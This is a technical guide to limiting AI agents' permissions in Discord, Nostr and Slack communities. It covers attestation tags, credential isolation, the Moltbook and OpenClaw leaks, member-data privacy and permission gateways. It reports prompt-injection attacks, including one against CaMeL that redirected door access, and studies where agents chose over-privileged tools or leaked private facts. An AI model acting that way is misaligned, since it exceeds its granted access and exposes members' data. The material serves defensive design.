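Suppose the operator wants to authorize the summariser to post chat messages until the end of 2026. The process, as the code library *nipOA* implements it, works like this:

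1. The summariser gets a key pair of its own and gives the operator its public key.
2. The operator writes the conditions: `kind=9&created_at<1798761600`. Nostr numbers its kinds of message, and Buzz uses 9 for chat. The longer number is the start of 1 January 2027, counted in seconds from the start of 1970.
3. The operator's software joins together the fixed text `nostr:agent-auth:`, the summariser's public key, a colon and the conditions.
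4. It calculates a short fingerprint of this text, called a hash, and signs it with the operator's secret key.
5. It puts the result in a tag with four parts: the word "auth", the operator's public key, the conditions and the signature.
6. The summariser attaches the tag to a message and signs the message with its own key.

To check the message, a program rebuilds the text from step 3, using the public key of whoever signed the message. It then checks the signature against the operator's public key and compares the message with the conditions. Even reordering the conditions makes the signature invalid.

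The tag travels with the messages and isn't a secret. Another agent could copy it, but the check would fail because the signed text contains the summariser's public key. A bot token has no such protection. The operator's secret key stays with the operator.

### What the conditions can limit

The conditions can limit the kind of message and set an earliest and latest time, but they can't name a channel or cap the number of posts. With `kind=9`, the summariser can post chat messages in any channel where the relay allows it, so staff still have to control its channel membership.

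An empty condition authorizes every kind of message with no end date, though the relay's own limits still apply. An operator might leave the field blank thinking that this gives the agent no permissions.

A Nostr message must meet every condition in its attestation, and it has only one kind. The conditions `kind=7&kind=9` therefore permit neither reactions (kind 7) nor chat messages (kind 9). To allow both, the operator can sign a separate tag for each kind and have the agent attach the one that matches its message. Attaching both tags to the same message would make the attestation invalid.

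An agent can get around the time limit because the check uses the date the agent writes in its message. In March 2027, someone with the summariser's key could date a message December 2026 and pass the check. A relay can prevent this by comparing the date with its own clock. It can also apply the time limit when the agent logs in, but it would need to check the login message's date in the same way. Since Buzz relays don't have to check attestations, an owner should test whether a forbidden message gets through before relying on any of these conditions.

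### Who can sign an attestation?

NIP-OA doesn't restrict signing attestations to the community owner, although practical advice for the live Buzz relay mentioned earlier is that only the community owner can sign one. The specification that *nipOA* follows refers to "an owner key", and the library lets any key except the agent's sign. It reads the signer's public key from the tag, so anyone with a key pair can produce a valid tag for an agent. Ross describes the same arrangement in Buzz, where one owner can run several agents and sign an authorization for each.

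A relay may still reject an agent that has a valid attestation. A stranger could create a new key pair and use it to vouch for their own agent, so the operator of a relay that admits agents by attestation must also decide whose signatures to accept. One relay might accept signatures from any member and another only from the community owner. This could explain why the developer on the live relay needed the owner's signature. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, tells operators to add the tag if their relay uses NIP-OA for membership.

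The owner key is safer when operators can sign for their own agents, because it can then stay offline. If the community owner has to sign for every new agent, the key has to come out of storage each time. Relays should accept operators' signatures where they can. An operator whose agent can't get in should try signing with their own member key before asking the community owner to sign.

### Using a secret without seeing it

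An agent can leak any secret it can read. An injected instruction might cause it to post the secret, and malicious software running beside it might copy the file that contains it. Operators can avoid both by keeping the secret in a separate program that uses it for the agent.

For a Nostr key, that program can be a signing service. Jorgenclaw, an account that identifies itself as an AI agent, describes one that keeps keys in the protected memory of a Linux computer. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the same machine. It sends each message to the service through a local connection and gets back a signature, but it can't read or export the key. This prevents an attacker who takes over the container from stealing the key from it, though one who takes over the whole machine might still be able to.

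Claude Tag does something similar with the credentials for connected tools. Anthropic stores each credential separately and links it to a channel's identity. When Claude sends a request to a connected tool, the system adds the credential at the network boundary, where traffic leaves Claude's environment. The credential is never in the text Claude reads, so a prompt injection can't make Claude repeat it. The system also blocks requests to any host that an administrator hasn't allowed.

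Neither method prevents misuse while the agent is connected. A misled summariser could ask the signing service to sign a scam message, and the signature would be valid. Claude could delete records from a connected database, or read out other secrets stored there, without learning the password. Strangers may also be able to read what Claude posts to an allowed host, such as a public code repository. Anthropic records every network call made with the agent's credentials, which helps an administrator find out what happened but doesn't undo it.

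The signing service can prevent some misuse by checking what it signs. The summariser's service could sign only chat messages for *papers*, within the hourly limit. These checks matter even more if the service holds a person's key, because a misled agent could otherwise obtain an attestation for an attacker's key, and that attestation could outlast the agent.

The software around an agent can also be permissive, even when the agent's key is stored securely. Nous Research's *Buzz Integration* warns that Buzz's desktop app automatically approves Hermes's requests to use its tools, and advises operators to keep such agents "owner-only". If other members could instruct the agent, they might get it to use those tools without having access to its key.

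### The Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers found a database key within minutes. The key was in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser.

This type of key is safe to publish if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the entire database. Wiz could read every registered agent's token, and anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys that agents had sent each other as plain text.

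News reports gave different totals. All the figures trace back to the same discovery, and Wiz's own report is the best guide to them.

| Data | Wiz's figure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | 1.5 million | Moltbook logins, one per registered agent |
| People who registered agents | About 17,000 | An average of 88 agents each |
| Email addresses | 35,000 | Wiz's headline total |
| Addresses on a sign-up list for another product | 29,631 | Found later in a separate table |
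| All records | About 4.75 million | Includes posts, votes and other data |

The token counts match across sources. The "API keys for 1.5 million agents" mentioned in Fortune (2026) were Moltbook's own tokens, though the phrase could suggest keys to outside accounts. The OpenAI keys in private messages were a separate leak and were not counted.

Sources agree less on the number of email addresses. Fortune also gives more than 35,000, but Neowin's headline gives over 20,000 and *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (Salmon, 2026) gives about 30,000, which is close to the sign-up list alone. Adding that list to one address for each of the 17,000 people would give about 46,600, well above Wiz's total. Some people may have been in both tables or registered without an email address, but Wiz doesn't break down its total. The figure to use is 35,000, though it may not include every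 address on the sign-up list.

Wiz could also change the database. After Moltbook's first two fixes had blocked access to the tables with tokens and private messages, Wiz edited an existing post to show that anyone could still edit posts. An attacker could have injected instructions into posts that thousands of agents read. Moltbook finished its fixes about three hours after Wiz reported the problem. O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently.

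Narrower permissions for the agents wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the fault was in Moltbook's database, but they could have limited what a thief gained. A stolen Moltbook token gave control of an agent's Moltbook account, whereas a stolen OpenAI key could run up charges on an account unrelated to Moltbook. The platform could also have stored only a hash of each token. It could still have checked a token at login by hashing it, but someone who copied the database would have had no tokens to use.

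### The exposed OpenClaw panels

The OpenClaw exposure happened on operators' own computers. OpenClaw has a control panel where an operator manages an agent and its connections. O'Reilly found hundreds of these panels using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to Kirk, many operators had misconfigured the proxy server that is supposed to screen traffic to the panel. The panels held API keys, bot tokens and signing keys, along with private messages and whole conversation histories. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's report, adds that some gave root access, or full control of the computer.

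Anyone could find far more panels than they could open. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that eight of the panels he examined by hand had no authentication. The others had varying levels of protection. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports that a later scan by the security firm SecurityScorecard found panels at 42,900 internet addresses. The scan classed 15,200 OpenClaw installations as vulnerable to a takeover of the computer they ran on. It did not count actual break-ins.

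Each panel stored the secrets for everything its agent could use, so a stranger who opened it would get the combined access of all those credentials. An operator might have given the agent a narrow Discord role and a separate read-only login for the calendar, but the stranger would get both, plus any owner key stored with them.

### Storing and replacing tokens

Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, advises against keeping long-lived secrets in plain-text configuration files that the agent can read, and recommends short-lived tokens issued by an intermediary instead. Okta sells such services, but the exposed panels support his advice, because an expired token would have been of little use to whoever found it.

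The summariser needs its own token or key for the community and a key for its language model provider. Its operator should keep both secrets out of the prompt, the agent's notes and every chat channel, including private ones. The model key should have a spending limit and be used only by the summariser, so that a thief can't run up a large bill or disrupt other programs.

For a routine replacement, the operator can install the new token before cancelling the old one, if the service allows two at once, so that the agent keeps working. After a leak, the operator should cancel the old token immediately, even if the agent stops. Anyone who copied the token can use it until it is cancelled, even if the source of the leak has been fixed. Staff should then check the log for anything the account did after the leak, especially new webhooks, invitations and role changes.

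## Access to member data

Member data is information about the people in a community, from their public posts to the notes that staff keep about their behaviour. If a member's email address leaks, the operator cannot cancel it as they could a leaked token. An agent that can read member data can do harm without any power to ban or delete, so staff have to decide what an agent may learn separately from what it may do.

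### Eight kinds of member data

The table is ordered roughly from the least sensitive data to the most. The raid alarm is a program that wakes a volunteer when a raid begins.

| Member data | Role that needs it | Role that only finds it convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Moderator, to find scams | Announcer, to match the tone of recent conversations |
| One member's profile | Newcomer helper, to see which roles the person asking has | Summariser, to suit a summary to the poster's field |
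| Full member list | Administrator's assistant, to check who holds each role | Newcomer helper, to greet people by name |
| Presence (who is online, and what they are doing) | Raid alarm, to find a volunteer who is awake | Announcer, to post at the busiest hour |
| Email addresses | Newsletter program, to send the newsletter | Administrator's assistant, to tell apart two members with the same name |
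| Private channels | The staff's own agent, to answer in the staff channel | Helpdesk assistant, to give fuller answers |
| Direct messages | Newcomer helper, to answer messages sent to it | Moderator, to look for harassment between members |
| Moderation notes | Moderator, to tell a first offence from a fifth | Newcomer helper, to prepare for difficult members |

Which data is most sensitive differs between communities. In the reading community, anyone who joins can see who else is there, but in a support group for people escaping abuse, a list of names alone could put someone in danger. Data also becomes more sensitive as it accumulates. One public post usually reveals little, but three years of one person's posts may reveal their employer, health and daily routine.

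Even a role that needs a type of member data seldom needs all of it. The moderator agent needs to know how many warnings a member has had, so the software can give it the count and withhold the volunteers' notes. Access to presence data, which shows who is online, is the hardest to justify. To find out which of six volunteers is awake, the raid alarm would have to receive the status of all 2,000 members, whereas a rota would show whom to alert without using any presence data.

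### Looking up one member or following all of them

A member might use a slash command (a typed command that Discord passes to the bot) to ask the newcomer helper how to get the *Reader* role. The request includes that member's nickname, roles and permissions, so the helper doesn't have to look anything up. If the question is about someone else, the helper can fetch just that person's profile.

A continuous feed delivers data about everyone, including members who have never spoken to the agent. Discord controls access to its most sensitive data with three settings called privileged intents, which are off until the developer turns them on. ("Guild" is Discord's technical word for a server.)

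| Privileged intent | What it opens | What a bot can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guild Members | The full member list, and a notice whenever someone joins, leaves or changes their profile or roles | Fetch one member by ID, or search by the start of a name |
| Guild Presences | Each member's status, current activity and type of device | Get the approximate number of members online |
| Message Content | The text, attachments and polls in messages | Read direct messages to the bot, messages that mention it and some replies to it |

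Suppose each of the 2,000 members goes online and offline five times a day. An agent with Guild Presences would receive 20,000 notices a day, from which it could estimate when each member sleeps. The announcer only needs to determine when the community is busy, and the approximate count is enough for that.

Discord advises developers to check whether they need an intent, because many turn one on out of habit or because they followed a tutorial. A bot that waits for typed commands such as "!help" has to read every message to find them, but a bot that uses slash commands does not. A member can also right-click a message and choose one of the bot's commands, which sends the bot the full message. Without the Message Content intent, a bot is still notified when someone posts in its channel, but the text is blank.

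Discord's *Change Log* records a new way for bots to search a server's messages, which requires the Message Content intent and the Read Message History permission. An agent with both can find what a member wrote long before the agent joined the server.

Even if each lookup returns only one person, a misled agent could work through the whole member list by searching for names beginning with A, then B, and so on. The operator's software should therefore restrict the agent to the profile of whoever is asking, or cap the number of lookups per hour.

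According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, a bot searching with its own token must include an "action token", which Slack supplies when someone messages or mentions the bot. An app using a person's token doesn't need one. A single search can still return more data than the agent needs. In Slack's example, an agent has to find out which of two colleagues named Jason the user means, and the search returns both men's email addresses, job titles and time zones, when their names and job titles would have been enough.

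### Discord reviews apps above 10,000 users

Until June 2026, Discord reviewed an app's use of privileged intents only after the app was in 100 servers. A bot in a single very large server could therefore follow all its members without a review. Since 10 June, according to Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review*, Discord has counted the unique users an app can reach across all its servers, and above 10,000 the developer must apply for access. The developer has 90 days to apply and must reapply every year. According to Discord's *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers*, the yearly check is needed because an app's purpose may change after approval.

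The summariser reaches 2,000 people. Its operator can turn on all three intents in the developer settings without applying to anyone. Discord still forbids access that the app doesn't need, but it doesn't check beforehand, so the staff have to do so.

Bot operators and community staff can borrow Discord's standard for justifying access to member data. Discord doesn't accept "My bot needs message content" as a reason, but gives scanning for phishing links and known scams as a better one. Once a year, the operator could name the feature that uses each intent and turn off any intent without one. Staff should do the same for a large public bot that has passed Discord's review, because Discord assesses what the bot does in general, not whether their community uses those features.

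### Where the data goes after an agent reads it

Suppose a member named Dana tells the newcomer helper, in the welcome channel, that she'll miss Thursday's discussion because of a hospital appointment. The helper's software sends her message to the company that runs the language model, which may keep a copy for a time. The software may also log the message on the operator's computer. If the helper has long-term memory, the model may save a note such as "Dana is in hospital on Thursdays". A week later, someone in *general* asks who could lead the next session, and the helper replies that Dana can't because she is in hospital on Thursdays.

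ClawHub lists *Agent Discordbot*, an add-on that lets an agent run a Discord bot. An automated security check on the listing page warns that the add-on has the agent keep user IDs, aliases and preferences between sessions without a prominent privacy warning. The add-on can also take a snapshot of a whole server. The check recommends clearing the memory file periodically, but the operator would have to do this and may not know the file exists.

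If Dana deletes her message, Discord removes it from its own systems, although it may keep public posts for 180 days to two years for purposes such as training models to detect violations. Deleting the message doesn't remove the copies held by the model provider or the operator.

Deleting a member's message may not remove its information from an agent's memory. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user wants to remove their location from a conversation. Deleting the two messages that match isn't enough, because someone could work out the location from two later ones. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such memories paraphrase messages and draw on one another, so deleting a message leaves them in place. *Forget the Lineage* also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0,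 a widely used memory program, copies the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

Some systems rank old memories lower in searches instead of deleting them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't satisfy a deletion request, because the right query can still retrieve those memories.

Stored notes make withdrawing a permission less effective. If staff remove the helper from the welcome channel, Discord refuses its next request to read there. But the helper can still answer from its notes, which are on the operator's computer, where Discord's permission checks don't apply. With a 30-day limit on everything the helper stores, its last copy would be deleted 30 days after staff ended its access. Without a limit, it can keep what it has read indefinitely, and the notes may leak with the database that holds them, as Moltbook's private conversations did.

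Asking the agent what it remembers is a poor test of deletion. *MemCut* (2026) tests forgetting with 456 invented secrets. It measures how often the agent's ordinary search recovers a secret after deletion, and how often the same model recovers the secret when given every surviving memory connected to it. In a hypothetical case where the ordinary search recovers 10 secrets out of 100 and the full set of memories yields 40, someone who only questioned the agent would miss at least 30 of the 40, or 75%. Staff who want to know whether Dana's note is gone should have the operator search the stored files.

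### Contextual integrity

Dana mentioned her appointment in a channel that anyone could read, but she might still object to the helper repeating it to people who had asked about something else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains such objections in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which argues that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but wouldn't expect to reach a bank's loan officer.

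Whether it is proper to share information depends on who sends and receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people passed it on. Discord's permission check covers very little of this, establishing only that the helper may read the welcome channel and post in *general*. It therefore allows the helper to move Dana's news from one to the other, whether or not that is proper.

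An agent's memory can expose private information even if no one has mentioned a private fact. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group and saves the methods that worked in one member's crystallography experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent uses those notes in its answer and reveals the direction of unpublished work.

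### An experiment with group conversations

An operator might simply tell an agent which people may know which information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in 562 artificial workplace conversations. In each, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about them. The notes mix something sensitive, such as a health condition, with practical preferences, such as avoiding late shifts. At the end of the conversation, a colleague asks a legitimate question that the assistant can answer from the preferences alone. A second language model judges whether the reply states or strongly implies the sensitive information.

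Ruzzetti and colleagues compared private and group replies by telling the assistant either that only the person asking would see its answer or that the group would. In both conditions, a note identified the people who shouldn't receive the sensitive information.

| Model | Replies that leaked, one-to-one | Replies that leaked, group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.88% | 23.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.22% | 26.71% |
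| Qwen3 14B | 40.99% | 63.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.50% | 60.87% |

Six of the seven models tested leaked more in the group, and the leak rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini roughly doubled. Smaller models, which operators often run on their own machines to keep data away from a provider, leaked the most. Existing defences helped only partly and made the answers less useful.

The percentages don't predict how often an agent would leak in an ordinary community, because a model wrote the conversations and a careless answer to any of the final questions would have been wrong. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative, as is the fact that the leaks happened despite an explicit instruction. The two-week Discord study discussed in "What narrow permissions prevent and what they do not" includes a disclosure of emails that happened outside an artificial test.

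*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that some agents were more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. A community with several agents therefore can't assume that each will behave as it did when tested alone.

Ruzzetti and colleagues explain why groups are difficult for an agent. If N people can read a reply and the agent knows K private facts, it has to judge N × K combinations of reader and fact, and a single error is a leak. In *papers*, three private facts and 2,000 readers make 6,000 combinations. An agent that knows no private facts has no combinations to judge.

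Software can keep K low by withholding data before the model sees it. Slack's search interface returns only public results when someone uses it from a public channel, even if that person has given the app access to their private channels. When someone uses it from a channel shared with another company, it returns results only from that channel.

### Legal and platform rules

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, is close to least privilege applied to information. The same article forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The law exempts purely personal or household activities, but a community open to anyone would have difficulty claiming this exemption.

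Discord requires developers to comply with the GDPR where it applies. Its *Developer Policy* (2024) allows an app to use data only for the app's stated function. The policy prohibits profiling users, and it prohibits training AI models on message content without Discord's express permission.

Sending a message to a language model for an answer shares it with another company, even though it isn't training. Discord's *Developer Terms of Service* (2024) permit this sharing if the company is a service provider that has agreed in writing to use the data only on the developer's behalf. An operator who pastes members' messages into a consumer chatbot that learns from its users' conversations would probably break both documents. The terms also require developers to encrypt stored data and to delete it promptly when the app no longer needs it, when the member asks or when the app shuts down.

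Slack's policy for app developers (2024) bans training a language model on members' data "under any circumstances" and requires consent for storing it. When a user deletes an app, the developer has 14 business days to delete the associated data. In May 2025, Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced tighter limits on how third-party apps store, use and share data. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarises the new terms as a ban on bulk exports, lasting copies and indexes, and using the data in language models.

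Slack's guide to its search interface shows that that last ban does not rule out every AI agent made by another company, although its literal wording would. An app may pass search results to a language model as context for an answer, but it must not store them, copy them or train on them. An agent that saved notes on what it found would probably break that rule. Slack (2025) later clarified that the section of its terms on this interface applies only to third parties, so a community that builds its own agent may have more freedom. The guide makes no such exception, so an operator should ask Slack before relying on one.

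### What the summariser reads, stores and deletes

The summariser can work without any privileged intent. Members mention it when they post a paper, which gives it the text of that one message. If someone forgets, any other member can right-click the post and choose "Summarise". This is slightly less convenient than automatic summaries, but the summariser no longer receives the text of the other messages in *papers*.

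Discord attaches the poster's name and ID to each message. The operator's software should remove them before it calls the model, since a summary of a paper doesn't depend on who posted it. If a post consists of a link and a remark about a hospital appointment, the software can pass on just the link.

| What the summariser handles | Where it goes | When the operator deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| The link and the paper's text | The model provider | The local copy, once the summary is up; the provider's copy, after the shortest period its contract offers |
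| The paper's address and the IDs of the post and the summary | The operator's database, to prevent duplicates | After 90 days, or sooner if the member deletes the post |
| The time and result of each action, without any message text | The operator's log | After 30 days |

These retention periods are judgements, and a community could justify different ones. If staff delete a log after a day, it won't help when someone reports a bad link the following week, but keeping it for years creates a record of who posted what. A longer period is easier to justify if the log leaves out the message text.

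If the community retires the summariser, the operator has to delete all three rows and make sure the provider deletes its copies too. The summaries can stay in the channel because they describe papers, not members.

### Should a helper remember the people it helps?

A strict rule against memory would make the newcomer helper worse at its job. A blind member may have to tell it every week that she can't use screenshots, and a statistician may get the same beginner's explanation each time. A volunteer who forgot such things would seem careless, and members may reasonably prefer an agent that remembers them.

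Consent solves part of this problem. The helper could save a note only when a member asks it to, show them the exact wording, and let them delete it later. Discord's ban on profiling is another reason for this approach, because a preference that a member chose to record is easier to defend than a description the helper assembled from their messages. But members can consent only for themselves, so if Ben asks the helper to remember that Dana is ill, it should refuse.

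Pseudonyms protect members less than they appear to. The operator can file notes about each member under a random code and store the list matching codes to names elsewhere, which helps if someone steals only the notes. But in a community of 2,000, a note about "a textile historian in Leiden who is recovering from surgery" identifies its subject without a name. Such notes are still personal data under the GDPR.

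Giving each member a separate memory offers stronger protection. The operator's software identifies the requesting account and loads only that person's notes, much as Claude Tag separates the memories of private channels. *AIM* (2026) describes a system where a model labels each memory as private or shared, and ordinary code keeps the private ones out of everybody else's searches. Prompt injection can't change what the code does with a label, but the model may have applied the wrong label. The helper can avoid that risk by treating every note about a person as private.

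In Zhang and colleagues' least-privilege design, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the details the task requires and ends when the task does. A misled temporary agent can therefore reveal one preference but not the whole profile.

These measures don't remove the conflict between usefulness and privacy. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents with shared memory at 2,218 points in 91 long conversations, checking whether they gave useful answers, withheld information from people not entitled to it and forgot what users had asked them to delete. These aims consistently conflicted across the systems tested.

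For the reading community, the helper should remember only what a member has asked it to save, load those notes only in private messages with that member, and delete them after six months without use. The blind member then gets descriptions instead of screenshots whenever she messages the helper privately. In the welcome channel she still has to ask for descriptions, because giving them automatically could reveal to everyone else that she is blind.

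## Temporary permissions and enforcement outside the model

The operator of the moderation agent could write "do not ban anyone" in its prompt or withhold the Ban Members permission. The agent might behave the same way for months in either case. But if it has the permission, it can still ban people despite the instruction, because Discord checks the account's permissions and never receives the prompt.

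### How far an instruction restrains an agent

Agents often use more power than they need even when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. In one task, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skipped the usual checks. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

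Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks before they had tried every ordinary tool. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 tasks after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

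*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models given the same tasks with two kinds of help. One was an instruction to use the fewest permissions needed and to retry a failed tool before choosing a more powerful one. The other was a label on each tool rating its power from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest rise in tasks completed without a powerful tool.

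| Help given | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Even with both instructions and labels, it used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the tasks, although it never needed to. The ordinary tools always worked on the second attempt, so retrying was more effective in the test than it would be in a long outage. Instructions and labels still take little effort and are worth having, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels in addition to enforcement.

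### A gateway between the agent and the platform

A language model can't ban anyone by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should check permission before carrying out each request. The operator can do this with a gateway, a program that compares each request with rules the staff have written and then forwards it to Discord or refuses it. Even if a prompt injection changes what the model requests, it can't change those rules.

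This works only if the agent can neither edit the gateway nor bypass it. An agent that can change the file containing the rules has the same power O'Hara had over the access list. If the agent can run commands on its operator's computer, the gateway must therefore run on another machine or under a system account the agent can't use. The gateway must also hold the bot token, since an agent with its own copy could send requests straight to Discord.

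Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a system in which agents borrow permissions for short periods. They say their most demanding assumption is that agents can act only through the program that issues permissions. A password left inside a tool is enough to violate this assumption.

### A temporary permission to ban one account

Suppose a raid begins at three in the morning and the moderation agent times out the raiders. One of them, account 4471, has been posting members' home addresses. The account could still read the channels and collect more addresses during a timeout, so the agent asks for a ban. The raid alarm has already woken a volunteer.

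1. The agent sends the gateway a request to ban account 4471, with the IDs of three messages as evidence.
2. The gateway applies the staff's policy, which allows bans only for accounts that joined within the past hour, and only with a volunteer's approval. It gets the joining time from Discord, not from the agent.
3. The gateway shows the volunteer the account, its joining time, the three messages and the proposed action.
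4. The volunteer presses "Approve". The gateway accepts this only from the volunteer's own login, so the agent can't approve its own request.
5. The gateway creates a temporary grant for one ban of account 4471 within five minutes, without deleting the account's old messages.
6. The agent uses the grant. The gateway checks the account and the time again, then sends the ban to Discord. If Discord returns an error, the agent can retry until the five minutes are up.
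7. The grant lapses after the ban succeeds or the time runs out. The gateway logs the request, the policy's result, the volunteer's name and the outcome. It logs refused requests too.

If a raider misleads the agent after step 5, the agent can use the grant only to ban an account that the volunteer had already agreed to ban. The notice in step 3 is also harder to manipulate because the gateway writes it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend this because an injected instruction may control the agent's explanation.

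Discord can't issue such a narrow permission itself. If staff gave the agent Ban Members for five minutes, it could ban everyone below its role in that time. The gateway can instead issue bans through a separate bot account that has Ban Members, without ever giving the agent that account's token. Staff have to guard the token and the gateway's code, because a leaked token or a bug in the code could expose the whole community.

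In June 2026, Anthropic described plans for a similar grant in Claude Tag that would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

When an agent's permission to read something lapses, what it read stays in its context (the text it is working from), much as the newcomer helper kept its note about Dana. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa deal with this by applying Meta's Rule of Two to everything the agent has held during a session. An agent that has read both private data and untrusted text can't get permission to post publicly, even if it no longer has access to the private data. The restriction ends only when the operator discards the agent's context.

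### What a gateway can narrow

The ban request involves several limits, and each leaves something for the others to catch.

| What the gateway limits | Rule for the moderation agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | No ban tool until a grant exists | It misuses the timeout tool |
| Calls it may make | No more than a set number of timeouts an hour | It times out the wrong person |
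| Arguments (the details of a call) | Only recent accounts, for up to 12 hours | It times out an innocent newcomer |
| Data that comes back | The number of past warnings, without staff notes | It reveals the number |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Message text only, for a sub-agent that translates | It mistranslates a message |

Hiding tools works well when a task has clear stages. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that plans its steps before it reads any outside text and then gets only the tool for the current step. While it calculates a total, for example, it has no tool for sending email, so a prompt injection at that point can't make it send one.

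Fixing the order of an agent's calls in advance doesn't protect the arguments passed to them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked CaMeL, a system that plans calls this way. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message. CaMeL made the planned calls in order but gave the attacker access. A raider could similarly trick the moderation agent into requesting a ban for a volunteer's account, which is why the policy checks when the account joined.

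The gateway can also limit what untrusted text reaches the agent. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the raw text to a separate model that has no sensitive tools and returns only fixed fields. For moderation, these might be "contains a scam link" and "contains a home address", each answered yes or no. An instruction hidden in the text could still cause a false answer, but no new command could reach the agent that has the tools.

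Sub-agents can together exceed a limit if each gets a fresh allowance. If the moderation agent may delete ten messages an hour and starts five sub-agents with the same limit, the six agents could delete 60 an hour. Surapani and colleagues hold that permissions should only get narrower as one agent passes them to another. In Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal, sub-agents share their parent's allowance and any restrictions it is under because of what it has read.

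### Experiments with enforcement

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system, meaning its rules apply whatever the agent decides. It labels each tool by what it reads or changes, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. SEAgent also records how information moves between tools and agents. One rule blocks a change of moderate or high sensitivity if untrusted text from outside came earlier in the chain. Ordinary code applies the rules, so there is no model at this step for an injection to mislead.

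The attack tests included AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Injections succeeded in 39.14% of attempts against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On the Slack tasks alone, the rate fell from 84.13% to zero. Ji and colleagues tested attacks by one agent on another only through a case study, in which SEAgent blocked a malicious search agent's request for a smart-lock agent to open a door.

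Iyer and Babu tested their tool-hiding method on 240 injection attempts, using an artificial agent that always obeyed an injection if it could see the necessary tool. When every tool was visible, all the attacks succeeded. Showing only the tools for the next step reduced the success rate to 25%, and also requiring trusted authorization for risky tools reduced it to zero. These two reduced rates were the same for each of the seven real models.

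| System | Successful attacks | Tasks or calls done correctly | Wrong refusals | Delay or extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, one-tool tasks | 39.14% → 0% across AgentDojo | 70.33% → 74.73% | 0% | 10.80 → 9.00 seconds |
| SEAgent, two-tool tasks | Same test | 79.27% → 71.34% | 0% | 10.43 → 11.16 seconds |
| SEAgent, three or more tools | Same test | 63.43% → 67.91% | 5.13% | 15.54 → 12.79 seconds |
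| Iyer and Babu, recommended setting | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% | About 17% more text for real models to process than with step-by-step hiding alone |
| Iyer and Babu, low risk penalty | 100% → 0% | 100% → 89% | 50% of tasks that needed an authorized action | Not reported for real models |

SEAgent wrongly refused in two cases, both after the agent had read Wikipedia, which the testers had labelled untrusted. In Iyer and Babu's method, the operator sets a penalty that controls how strongly the software avoids risky tools. When the penalty was too low, the software blocked more legitimate work because it chose a short route through a risky tool, found that the agent lacked authorization, and stopped instead of taking the longer authorized route.

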